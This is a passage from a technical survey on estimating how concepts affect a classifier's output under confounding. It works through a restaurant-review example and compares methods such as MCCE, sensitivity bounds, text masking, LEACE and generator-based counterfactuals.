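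Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which narrows this range. Let p₁ be the share of reviews with a service complaint that also have a food complaint, and let p₀ be the share of reviews without a service complaint that have a food complaint. The average score without a service complaint is 0.78, so a review with neither complaint must score 0.78 + 0.6p₀. This can't exceed 1, so p₀ is at most 0.37. Similarly, a review with both complaints must score 0.32 − 0.6(1 − p₁), which can't be negative, so p₁ is at least 0.47. Therefore p₁ exceeds p₀ by at least 0.10, and the effect lies between −0.40 and +0.14. This rules out the unadjusted difference, but the effect could still be positive or negative.

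Reading a small sample helps far more. If the analyst reads 100 reviews from each pile and finds 80 food complaints in one and 20 in the other, the estimate is −0.46 + 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to −0.03. These methods are useful only if food complaints are easier to edit than service complaints, because otherwise the analyst could measure the effect of a service complaint directly. In epidemiology, where researchers can't edit the confounder, *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (2026) derives bounds from partial information about it.

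### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Imperfect labels remove only part of the bias. Suppose annotators label 1,000 reviews from the running example for food complaints, and a random 10% of their labels are wrong. Of the 400 reviews with both complaints, 360 keep the correct food label. Another 10 reviews join them by mistake, from the 100 that complain only about the service. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

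| Food label | Service complaint | Reviews | Share with a real food complaint | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 370 | 97% | 0.216 |
| yes | no | 130 | 69% | 0.485 |
| no | yes | 130 | 31% | 0.615 |
| no | no | 370 | 3% | 0.884 |

Among reviews with the same food label, the difference is about −0.27, so the adjusted estimate is −0.27 instead of the true −0.10. Nearly half of the original bias of −0.36 remains, because reviews with the same food label still differ in how often they actually complain about the food. Labeling more reviews with the same error rate wouldn't reduce this bias. With 5% of the labels wrong, the estimate is −0.20, and with 30% wrong, it is −0.42, almost as bad as not adjusting.

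Label noise that seriously harms adjustment may do little harm in training. In *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), corrupting each concept label with 30% probability lowered main-task accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. Good main-task accuracy therefore does not show that the concept labels are good enough for adjustment.

In the running example, the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted difference and the true effect. This order isn't guaranteed if a food complaint raises the score of reviews with a service complaint and lowers the score of the others. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) gives conditions under which it still holds. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) shows how the bias depends on the error rates, how common the confounder is and how strongly it affects the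 outcome. Errors in the food complaint labels don't bias the estimate if f ignores food complaints.

An analyst who knows the annotators' error rate, for example from carefully checking a sample, can correct the estimate. Annotators mark 74% of the reviews with a service complaint as also complaining about food, so the true share is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80. For the other reviews, it is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20. With these shares and the weight of −0.6, the omitted-variable formula again gives −0.10. This assumes that annotators have the same error rate whether or not a review complains about the service.

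A missing label is also different from a label of "absent". If annotators overlook a random half of the food complaints and the analyst counts those reviews as having none, the adjusted estimate is −0.35. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this problem in image data, where the original training procedure treated every unchecked concept as absent. An audit of 453 image–concept pairs found this assumption unsafe.

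### Can observed data at least rank the concepts?

An auditor might settle for knowing which of two concepts has the larger effect. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it always ranks effects correctly. They prove that adding one unobserved confounder can make a method fail this test if the method uses only observed data. In their theorem, those data are the inputs, the classifier's outputs and the labels for the concept being explained.

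The proof constructs a second classifier that gives the same outputs on all observed data but reacts differently to interventions. Suppose that a service complaint changes the score by −0.10 and a noise complaint changes it by −0.20. Now add a hidden concept H that is present exactly when the service complaint is, and define a new classifier

f′ = f − 0.2T + 0.2H

In every observed review, T equals H, so the two new terms cancel and f′ gives the same score as f. An intervention that adds a service complaint without changing H makes T and H differ. The service complaint then changes the score by −0.30, a larger drop than the noise complaint causes, which reverses their order under f. Because the observed data are identical for f and f′, the method must give the same ranking for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

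The general proof does the same with any two concepts whose effects differ by d. It adds terms of size 2d, which turn a difference of d into −d. (The printed proof has the signs of the two terms the wrong way round, which would increase the difference to 3d, but swapping them fixes it.)

The theorem proves only that for every data-generating process, some modified process and some classifier would mislead the method. It doesn't show that such errors are common or that a particular classifier has this problem. The construction is also extreme in two ways. First, the hidden concept H completely determines the target concept, so overlap fails and adjusting for H would be impossible even with perfect labels. Second, f′ takes H as a direct input although H leaves no trace in the text, whereas a real text classifier receives only the text. Gat and colleagues suggest that H could stand for something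 that modifies the text before the classifier receives it.

Rankings can be wrong without any of this. If the running example also included a noise complaint with a weight of −0.2, unrelated to the other complaints, the unadjusted differences would be −0.46 for service and −0.20 for noise, but the true effects would be −0.10 and −0.20. Service would rank above noise even though noise has the larger effect.

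The theorem also states that methods based on approximate counterfactual inputs are always order-faithful. This is because Gat and colleagues' definition requires the errors in the resulting scores to average zero. Whether a language model's edits meet that condition has to be tested empirically.

*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in image generators. For both colored digits and celebrity faces, changing one training weight changed the generator's predictions of what an intervention would do but barely changed its fit to the observed images.

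### Modeling what the missing concepts leave behind

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to correct for missing concepts using the text. They assume that the classifier's output is a linear function of the complete set of concepts, and that a language model's representation of the text contains the information in the missing ones. From this representation they build *pseudo-concepts*, numbers that are uncorrelated with the annotated concepts. They then fit a linear model to predict the classifier's output from the annotated concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

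They tested MCCE on CEBaB, hiding one or two of its four concepts at a time. The reference was the change in the classifier's output between the original and edited versions of each review. One competitor, S-Learner, fits a model to the annotated concepts alone. Another, the Causal Proxy Model (CPM), trains on pairs of original and edited reviews, which MCCE doesn't need. With two concepts hidden, the average distances from the reference were:

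| Classifier | S-Learner | CPM | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE is clearly better than S-Learner and about as good as CPM. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from the missing concepts, but there is reason to doubt this, because adding variables to a least-squares regression can't change the coefficients of variables they are uncorrelated with.

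In the running example, suppose the representation captures the food complaint perfectly. The pseudo-concept is the part of Z that T doesn't predict, R = Z − 0.2 − 0.6T. Substituting this into f gives

f = 0.9 − 0.1T − 0.6(R + 0.2 + 0.6T) = 0.78 − 0.46T − 0.6R

The model now predicts every score exactly, but the coefficient on the service complaint is still −0.46. Gao and Chen present such coefficients as a global interpretation of the classifier, but the coefficients still contain all of the confounding.

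MCCE's estimates for individual reviews depend on what happens to R when the service label changes. If R stays fixed, each estimate is −0.46. S-Learner predicts an average score of 0.32 for any review with a service complaint and subtracts the review's actual score. For reviews without a service complaint, this gives −0.58 if the food was fine and +0.02 if it wasn't. These estimates also average −0.46, but they miss the true effect by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.36 for MCCE. A lower error on individual reviews therefore doesn't prove that a method's estimates are less confounded.

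If the analyst instead recalculates R with the new service label, as Gao and Chen's formula seems to require, the estimate is the correct −0.10. But this works because the representation in the example contains only the food complaint. A representation of a real review also contains the service complaint, which brings back the overlap problem. Other methods that recover missing concepts from the input, such as UnCoVAEr, also depend on what the representation contains.

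Gao and Chen tested MCCE on only one dataset, and they have no theory for choosing the number of pseudo-concepts. In one setting with nine variables for the annotated concepts, nine or twelve pseudo-concepts worked best.

### Labels as instruments

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses confounding between an input and its concept labels. Its main example is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 concepts such as "has a green back". Green light in a photograph changes the image and may also lead an annotator to report a green back on a bird that doesn't have one.

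One method uses the bird's species, the label the model has to predict, as an instrument. It replaces each concept label with the species average, then trains a network to predict these averages from the image. A further model predicts the species from the predicted concepts. If the lighting is unrelated to the species, its influence averages out. For example, an annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, but the species average was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected model predicted 0.11.

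In simulations, the corrected concepts were closer to the true ones than those of an ordinary model, whose bias did not shrink with more data. On the bird photographs, the model's top five guesses included the right species 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. The corrected model was also better at identifying concepts that it could ignore without losing much accuracy. None of these tests on real photographs compares an estimated concept effect with a known one.

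The instrument assumption is doubtful even for birds. Lighting and background depend on habitat, which depends on species; cormorants, for example, tend to appear near water. An instrument should also influence the outcome only through the treatment, but in Bahadori and Heckerman's equations the species influences the image both directly and through the concepts. They explain as much as possible through the concepts first and leave the rest to a separate model, but dividing the explanation this way does not make the instrument valid.

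The assumption is much worse for restaurant reviews, because bad food lowers the rating. In the earlier example, service complaints appear in 80% of thumbs-down reviews, which have an average score of 0.316, and in 20% of thumbs-up reviews, which have an average score of 0.784. A standard instrumental-variable estimate divides the difference in scores by the difference in service complaints, which gives −0.468 / 0.6 = −0.78. This is even further from −0.10 than the unadjusted difference.

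That calculation applies the idea of an instrument to the concept effect, which Bahadori and Heckerman don't estimate. They train a new model whose predictions pass through cleaned-up concepts, and they rank those concepts by how well they explain the labels. An auditor of an existing classifier instead wants to know how its output would change if one concept changed. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest that their cleaned concepts could also improve TCAV, which analyzes existing networks but doesn't measure the size of a concept effect.

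### How strong would a hidden concept have to be?

Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to remove the bias. It calculates how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound that doesn't require the score to be linear in the hidden concepts. For a model in which the target concept has a constant effect, it is

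|bias| ≤ √R²_Y · √(R²_T / (1 − R²_T)) · S

R²_Y and R²_T are the shares of the remaining variation in the score and in the target concept, respectively, that the hidden concepts explain after accounting for everything already in the analysis. S is the square root of the ratio of the score's remaining variance to the target concept's remaining variance, and the analyst can calculate it from the data.

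In the running example without food labels, the variance of the score within each pile is 0.0576 and the variance of the service complaint is 0.25, so S = √(0.0576 / 0.25) = 0.48. The analyst has to judge the other two quantities. R²_Y can safely be set to 1, its maximum, and for a fixed classifier this is not overly cautious. The score contains no chance, so whatever the annotated concepts don't explain must come from something else in the text. That leaves R²_T:

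| Share of variation in service complaints that hidden concepts explain | Largest bias | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | −0.62 to −0.30 |
| 36% | 0.36 | −0.82 to −0.10 |
| 48% | 0.46 | −0.92 to 0.00 |

The food complaint explains 36%, and the true effect is exactly at the end of that range. Hidden concepts would have to explain at least 48% to cast doubt on whether a service complaint lowers the score at all. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend comparing such figures with the strength of observed variables. If noise complaints explain only 5%, for example, 48% may seem implausible, but the missing concept could be stronger than the labeled ones.

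*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) applies this theory to text. An isolated effect is the effect of changing one property of a text while the distribution of everything else stays the same. The analyst has to represent everything else, and whatever the representation leaves out can cause omitted-variable bias. The paper mostly discusses readers' responses, but the same mathematics applies to a classifier's score.

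They summarize the result in a *robustness value*, the size of the estimate divided by S. The estimate has the correct sign if the product of the two square roots in the bound is smaller than this value. In the running example, the robustness value is 0.46 / 0.48 = 0.96 and the product for the food complaint is 0.75, so the sign is correct even though the estimate is more than four times too large.

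Lin and colleagues tested the approach on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided the true difference in effect. To judge what counts as a strong hidden variable, they left out known ones. Removing categories such as exercise or healing from their representation was not enough to change the sign of the estimate, and neither was masking the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". But the confidence intervals of all their estimates included zero, so the estimates were too imprecise to establish an effect, even if they were robust to missing variables.

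### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on their estimates, which come from a generative model that edits images. The first is to estimate the effect of the class label itself, which must matter to the classifier. For the colored digits, changing the digit had an estimated effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. The second is to estimate the effect of a dummy concept assigned to each image at random, which can't matter. Its estimated effect was 0.003.

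Goyal and colleagues caution that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right, although failing them suggests it is probably substantially wrong. The unadjusted difference passes both checks even in the running example, where it is off by 0.36. It is large for the label because a good classifier gives very different scores to different classes, and it is close to zero for a random dummy concept because such a concept is equally common alongside every other concept.

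The random dummy can't reveal confounding because it isn't correlated with anything. A stricter check would use a concept that often accompanies food complaints but that f ignores. A mention of stomach ache would work if adding it to reviews or removing it left the score unchanged. An estimated effect well away from zero for that concept would then reveal confounding. This check covers only the confounders that the chosen concept shares with the target concept.

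## Can a learned representation of the input stand in for the missing concepts?

A food complaint is in a review's text even if nobody has labeled it, so a program may be able to recover it. Adjusting for all the text doesn't work, because the text also reveals the service complaint. Several methods therefore look for a summary of the text that keeps the concepts the analyst needs to hold fixed and drops whatever only reveals the target concept.

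In the running example, the ideal summary is Z alone. Z still helps predict service complaints, with propensity scores of 0.2 and 0.8, because the two complaints tend to occur together. A summary without Z gives the unadjusted difference of −0.46. If the summary also captures the service complaint, inputs with and without that complaint never share the same summary, so they can't be compared. The analyst has to find a summary that captures Z but not the service complaint itself, without labels for Z.

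### Treatment leakage

Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, named one of these failures treatment leakage, which occurs when a text still depends on the treatment after the analyst accounts for the confounders. Their problem is slightly different from the restaurant audit. In their problem, the text is a source of information about a confounder, and the treatment happens outside the text. For example, a health record may describe how ill a patient was before a treatment, which the analyst needs to know, but it may also mention the treatment itself.

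One remedy is text distillation, which removes the passages that the treatment affected and then adjusts for the remaining text. The simplest version assumes that these passages don't overlap with the ones about the confounder. "The waiter was rude. The soup was cold." meets this condition, but "The waiter shrugged when we sent the soup back" doesn't, because it describes the service and the food together.

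Daoud and colleagues tested the idea on documents they generated with GPT-2. Some paragraphs reflected the treatment and others a hidden confounder. The true effect was 5.

| What the analyst adjusted for | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden confounder itself | 5.5 | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| Only the other, observed variables | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.1 |
| The full text | −7.0 | −9.4 to −4.6 |
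| The text without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| The text without the treatment or confounder paragraphs | −2.9 | −5.1 to −0.6 |

Adjusting for the full text gave a worse estimate than ignoring it. Removing too much of the text brought the estimate back to roughly what it was without the text. Daoud and colleagues could remove exactly the right paragraphs because they had recorded which ones those were. Even then, the estimate was 1.5 too low, although its interval includes the true value of 5. They suggest that analysts who can't distill a text may be better off not adjusting for it.

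### Two predictions as a summary

Gui and Veitch avoid having to decide which passages to remove. They study the reactions of human readers, such as whether a reader of the review books a table. They divide the text into three parts:

- words that depend only on the target concept, such as "the waiter was rude"
- words that depend only on other concepts, such as "the soup was cold"
- words that depend on both, such as "the waiter shrugged when we sent the soup back".

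The second and third parts can confound the comparison, so the analyst should hold them fixed. The first part can be left out, and without it the service complaint may no longer be perfectly predictable. Write C for the second and third parts together and Y for the reader's reaction. The quantity that Gui and Veitch estimate is a controlled direct effect:

CDE = E{ E[Y | C, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | C, do(T = 0)] }

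where the outer average covers only reviews with a service complaint. This differs from the concept effect in two ways. It is an average over part of the population, and it excludes any influence that the complaint has through words of the third kind. If half of the −0.10 in the running example came from sentences like the one about the shrugging waiter, the controlled direct effect would be −0.05.

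Nobody knows which words belong to C, so Gui and Veitch replace it with two numbers. Q(1, x) is the expected reaction to text x from a reader who perceives a service complaint, and Q(0, x) is the expected reaction from a reader who doesn't. Gui and Veitch assume that words of the first kind affect readers only by making them perceive a complaint, so both numbers depend only on C. They prove that adjusting for the two numbers is enough to recover the controlled direct effect, as long as C doesn't determine whether there is a service complaint.

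Suppose readers react according to the running example's formula, 0.9 − 0.1T − 0.6Z. For a review with no food complaint, the pair is Q(0, x) = 0.9 and Q(1, x) = 0.8. With a food complaint, it is 0.3 and 0.2. The pair is the ideal summary because it shows whether the review has a food complaint, even though nobody labeled food complaints, and gives no further information about the service complaint.

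Gui and Veitch train a small language model, DistilBERT, with three outputs. Two predict the reaction, one trained only on texts with the target concept and the other only on texts without it. The third predicts the target concept, which makes the network less likely to discard information about confounders. A separate model then estimates the propensity score from the two predicted reactions. Finally, double machine learning combines the predictions and the propensity scores. Its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so moderate errors in both do less harm than they would in a method that relied on one model.

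They tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The target concept was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcomes and set the true effect to 0 or 1. The unadjusted difference was off by about 1.07 with weaker confounding and 2.14 with stronger confounding. The new estimator was off by 0.002 to 0.114, while averaging the difference between the two predictions was off by 0.076 to 0.563.

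The method's stated uncertainty was less reliable. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of repetitions, though the simpler method's intervals almost never did. The error also depended heavily on the choice of propensity model. In one setting, it was 0.057 with logistic regression and 0.334 with a more flexible nearest-neighbor model. This may be because the learned predictions still contain traces of the target concept, which a flexible model can pick up.

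Imai and Nakamura point out that Gui and Veitch, like most earlier researchers, leave half of the separability assumption unstated, namely that the target feature doesn't determine the confounding features. They state it and learn their own summary, which they call a deconfounder. They have a language model generate each text or repeat it word for word, then learn the deconfounder from the model's internal representation of the text. In their simulations, this produced less bias than Gui and Veitch's method.

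### Masking the words that define the concept

Neubrander and colleagues remove the target concept before they learn a summary. Their method applies most directly when the analyst can list the words that define the concept, such as "rude", "ignored" and "slow" for a service complaint. The analyst deletes these words or replaces them with a placeholder, then trains a model on the remaining text.

They start from the bound on overlap discussed earlier. The better a summary predicts the target concept, the fewer texts can have propensity scores away from 0 and 1. Some of this predictive power is legitimate, because the confounders also predict the target concept.

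A summary can have the same error rate as the true confounders without capturing the confounding faithfully, though Neubrander and colleagues interpret equal error rates as a sign that it has. Suppose the summary is a copy of the service label with a random 20% of the values reversed. It predicts the service complaint exactly as well as the food complaint does, but adjusting for it gives −0.46 because it contains no information about food beyond what the service label provides. In practice, the analyst also doesn't know the true confounders' error rate.

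Their theorem on masking shows that if the masked text carries no information about the target concept beyond what the confounders carry, then any summary of it has at least as much overlap as the confounders do. This is because the propensity score given the summary is an average of the scores given the confounders. In the running example, those scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so each review's score given any summary of its masked text, however detailed, must lie between them.

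The theorem guarantees overlap, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary has kept the confounders. An empty summary would satisfy it too.

Placeholders can also reveal the concept. If every review with a service complaint contains exactly one listed word and the other reviews contain none, a model can detect the complaint by looking for the placeholder. Deleting the words avoids this problem when the model only counts words, as a topic model does. But a language model also uses grammar and word order, which deletion damages, so Neubrander and colleagues train their language model on texts with placeholders and then apply it to the original texts. In three of their four main tests, this was more accurate than applying it to masked texts.

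### Erasing every trace of the concept

Unlike masking, LEACE, a method for removing concepts from neural networks, doesn't require a list of words. It edits a representation so that no linear model can predict the chosen concept from it. However, LEACE removes too much when used for adjustment.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, Z and T. LEACE can keep only the part of Z that T doesn't predict, which is the pseudo-concept from the discussion of MCCE. As before, adjusting for it leaves the coefficient on the service complaint at −0.46. If the representation contained only Z, LEACE would have to delete Z altogether.

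Neubrander and colleagues compared masking and LEACE in 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5. They generated documents from 20 topics, with word frequencies based on Associated Press articles. One topic defined the target concept, another defined its absence, and the other 18 were potential confounders. The table gives the average bias for two adjustment methods, propensity score weighting and regression. Propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 are considered extreme.

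| Summary of the text | Documents with extreme propensity scores | Bias with weighting | Bias with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 20 topics, full text | 99.98% | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| 20 topics after LEACE | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 18 topics, masked text | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LEACE restored nearly perfect overlap and left all of the bias. Masking removed most of the bias while leaving almost as much overlap.

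The regression on the full text did fairly well despite having almost no overlap. The simulated outcomes were a linear function of the topics, so a linear regression could extrapolate correctly to cases where it had no documents to compare. But it had about twice the variance of the regression on masked text, and an analyst can't count on real outcomes being linear. In another simulated setting, where documents mixed more topics, the regression on the full text was so accurate that masking didn't improve it.

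Feldman and colleagues propose a related correction called residualization, which predicts the embedding from the strength of the target concept and subtracts that prediction. They designed it for experiments with texts that they generate by steering a language model toward a concept. In their simulations, it was much more accurate than adjusting for the full embedding. For ordinary reviews, it could fail in the same way as LEACE, because a linear version would also subtract the association between food and service complaints, which the adjustment needs.

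### Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes

Neubrander and colleagues also tested masking with a language model, on about 13,500 health and personal care products from Amazon. They combined all the reviews of each product into one document. They used word lists to define the target concept, positive rather than negative sentiment, and simulated outcomes with weaker or stronger confounding. Besides masking the words, they penalized propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 during training.

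They compared this with Pryzant and colleagues' TextCause algorithm and with Gui and Veitch's estimator. Because that estimator produced many extreme propensity scores, they ran one version that drops the documents with extreme scores and another that caps the scores. The table shows the average bias.

| Method | Yes-or-no outcome, weaker confounding | Yes-or-no outcome, stronger | Numerical outcome, weaker | Numerical outcome, stronger |
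|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.151 | 0.235 | 0.606 | 1.060 |
| TextCause | 0.153 | 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.778 |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores dropped | 0.051 | 0.049 | −0.107 | −0.161 |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores capped | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Masking with penalty | 0.029 | 0.100 | −0.043 | −0.067 |

Masking had the smallest bias in three of the four settings. In the second column, dropping extreme scores gave less bias, but the results varied so much between repetitions that masking's estimates were still closer to the truth on average.

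The test favors masking in two ways. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking could not have hidden them. They also estimated Gui and Veitch's propensity scores with a random forest, a very flexible model, and at least 85% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch had already found that several flexible models did much worse than logistic regression at this step.

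Further tests applied the masking and the penalty separately. For the yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty alone kept the propensity scores of 76% to 79% of documents between 0.1 and 0.9, with biases of 0.098 and 0.144. Masking alone kept only about 26% in that range, but the biases were smaller, at 0.036 and 0.052. So a summary with more overlap can give a worse estimate, as also happened with LEACE in the topic simulations. Checking propensity scores can show that a summary contains too much information about the target concept, but it can't show that the summary contains too little about the confounders.

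### Learning confounders from images

For images, which have no list of words to mask, *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* presents UnCoVAEr, a method that learns the missing confounders from the pixels. These confounders are unlabeled factors that are visible in an image and influence both the labeled concepts and the outcome. In photographs of faces, for example, make-up might be a confounder when the target concept is blonde hair.

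UnCoVAEr is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. An ordinary autoencoder could store make-up and hair color as two separate numbers or as two different blends of both, because either allows the same reconstruction. Adjusting for a blend would hold part of the hair color fixed along with the make-up.

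To rule out such blends, UnCoVAEr also uses the labeled concepts and the outcome during training. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the learned representation is sufficient for back-door adjustment. Such proofs typically require the model to have the right form and the hidden factors to vary enough with the additional variables, so the guarantee still depends on assumptions about the unlabeled factors.

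UnCoVAEr's estimates of concept effects had lower bias than those of methods that adjust for image features, generate counterfactual images or learn hidden variables in other ways. The paper's tests used MorphoMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with measured properties such as stroke thickness, and the celebrity photographs in CelebA.

Earlier results with autoencoders are a reason to test such guarantees on each new kind of data. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) examined CEVAE, an autoencoder for estimating causal effects when the confounder is hidden. CEVAE seemed to work reliably in some simple cases, but gave wrong effects when the hidden variable was given the wrong form or the data were complex. As with the image generators mentioned earlier, a model could fit the images well and still have such an error. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation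 under Unobserved Confounding* describes finding the full range of effects consistent with the observed data as an open question.

### When the outcome is a classifier's score

Gui and Veitch, Neubrander and colleagues, and Daoud and colleagues study outcomes that come from people or simulations, not the scores of a fixed classifier. We can therefore only infer from their methods' assumptions whether the methods work for f.

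Gui and Veitch's method is the most vulnerable. It assumes that a word like "rude" affects the outcome only by making the reader perceive a service complaint. But a classifier receives the words themselves, so it can give "service was a bit slow" and "the waiter was unforgivably rude" very different scores even if an annotator gives both the same label.

The earlier version of the running example with M, the harshness of the text about the service, shows what can go wrong:

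f = 0.9 − 0.1M − 0.6Z

Harshness varies among reviews with a service complaint and among those without one, so both predictors can learn how M affects the score. As before, once both have learned f perfectly, they agree on every text, and the estimated effect is zero instead of −0.10. Each prediction in the pair that was supposed to summarize the confounders then equals the score. The final step of Gui and Veitch's procedure doesn't help, because it averages the gaps between the actual scores and Q(0, x), which are all zero.

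In Gui and Veitch's simulations, the bias shrank as the predictions became more accurate. But here, better predictions, like richer embeddings, can make the estimate worse.

The method can still work for the original classifier, f = 0.9 − 0.1T − 0.6Z, which treats all service complaints alike. The predictor trained on reviews without complaints would learn 0.9 − 0.6Z. If it ignored the service words, which it had never seen, the estimate would be −0.10. A real classifier probably responds to both the presence of a complaint and its wording. With

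f = 0.9 − 0.05T − 0.05M − 0.6Z

the concept effect is still −0.10, but the method would find only the −0.05 that doesn't depend on harshness. An analyst can check for this problem by making a few complaints milder or harsher and running f again. If the scores change, the assumption fails.

The assumption is doubtful for human readers as well, since a furious complaint may put people off more than a mild one. The published simulations by Gui and Veitch and by Neubrander and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because both groups calculated the outcomes from the target concept and the confounders, so the exact wording had no influence of its own.

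Imai and Nakamura's deconfounder raises the same concern because it summarizes the features, other than the target concept, that influence the outcome. If f responds to harshness, the deconfounder may include harshness, which changes when someone adds a service complaint. Their separability assumption excludes features that change with the target concept, so the method would not apply. UnCoVAEr also uses the outcome to learn its representation. When that outcome is a classifier's score, the analyst would need to check that the representation hasn't captured part of the target concept's effect.

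Masking transfers more easily. The analyst learns a summary from reviews with the service words masked but still uses f's scores for the original reviews, so the service words influence the scores but are not in the adjustment set. In the example with M, suppose the summary contains the food complaint and nothing about the service. Among reviews that match on food, M averages 1 with a service complaint and 0 without one, so the estimated effect is −0.10, the correct value.

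This depends on the word list. If the list is too short, clues about the service remain. A demand for a refund or a row of exclamation marks may show how harsh the complaint was. If half of the variation in the summary's measure of harshness were noise, the estimate would shrink to −0.05, as in the earlier table of embeddings.

If the list is too long, it hides confounders. An analyst who masks "cold" because it can describe a waiter will also hide cold soup. Suppose masking makes a random quarter of the food complaints unrecognizable, so that the summary treats those reviews as having none. Among 1,000 reviews, the groups would be:

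| Food complaint in the summary | Service complaint | Reviews | Share with a real food complaint | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | 100% | 0.200 |
| yes | no | 75 | 100% | 0.300 |
| no | yes | 200 | 50% | 0.500 |
| no | no | 425 | 6% | 0.865 |

The weighted difference is −0.27. The propensity scores are 0.80 and 0.32, so overlap looks fine. In this example, a list that is too short moves the estimate toward zero, and one that is too long moves it toward −0.46. The two errors could cancel, so the list may be wrong even when the estimate is plausible.

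A classifier also makes it harder to decide what the summary must keep. Pryzant and colleagues study readers, so they can limit the adjustment to properties that readers perceive. But a classifier may respond to a review's length, its punctuation or a turn of phrase that no reader would notice. If such a feature is associated with service complaints and the summary leaves it out, the estimate is biased.

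On the other hand, f can score any number of reviews without recruiting more readers, so an analyst can train the summary on far more data than an experiment with people would provide. An analyst who can identify the words that express a service complaint can also rewrite them and run f again, whereas a customer who has already read the review can't respond to the new version as if the first reading had never happened.

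## Does changing or matching the input avoid the problem?

An auditor can compare a classifier's scores for the same review with and without a concept, because f returns a score for any text, including text that no diner wrote. A doctor can't do the same with a drug, since a patient who takes it can't also be observed without it. Let x be a review with no service complaint, and let x′ be the same review as it would have read with one. The average of f(x′) − f(x) over many reviews gives the concept effect, with no adjustment set or propensity score, because each review is compared with another version of itself.

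The auditor doesn't have x′, however. Someone has to write it, generate it or find a real review to stand in for it. Call the substitute x̂. The estimate is then off by the average of

f(x̂) − f(x′)

This term can reintroduce confounding. Suppose an editor adds service complaints to reviews in the running example and, in one case out of ten, also adds a food complaint to a review that had none. The average error is −0.6 × 0.1 = −0.06, so the estimate is −0.16 instead of −0.10. If the editor removed food complaints as often as they added them, the errors would cancel. But when two complaints usually occur together, an editor or a program that has learned from such reviews is likely to err in one direction.

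### Images from a generator

Goyal and colleagues made their substitutes with a variational autoencoder, the same type of network as UnCoVAEr. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Both also receive the image's class label and the value of the target concept, so the decoder can produce two images from the same list, one with the concept and one without it.

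This gives two estimators. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It picks a list of numbers at random, decodes it with and without the concept, and compares f's outputs for the two generated images. EncDec-CaCE encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept switched, and compares f's outputs for the real and generated images. It can therefore be used on selected images, such as those the classifier gets wrong. For example, one classifier was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a photograph of a woman with glasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman, and 0.40 after the generator removed the glasses.

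| Images and concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bars, red | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
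| Scenes, pasted object | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Dec-CaCE is within 0.06 of the true effect in every row, while EncDec-CaCE often gives only about half of it, possibly because the numbers the encoder extracts from a red bar still contain some of its redness, so switching the concept to green changes the color only partly. Dec-CaCE starts from randomly picked numbers, which carry no trace of a bar's color. For the colored digits, both estimators were within 0.005 of the true effect. For blonde hair, EncDec-CaCE was closer, but the reference value came from another generator that also edited real photographs.

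Goyal and colleagues warn that their generator, like models that fill in missing parts of an image, can reproduce correlations. For example, it can add cars when the analyst asks for a bicycle. They expect their method to reduce confounding, but probably not to remove it completely.

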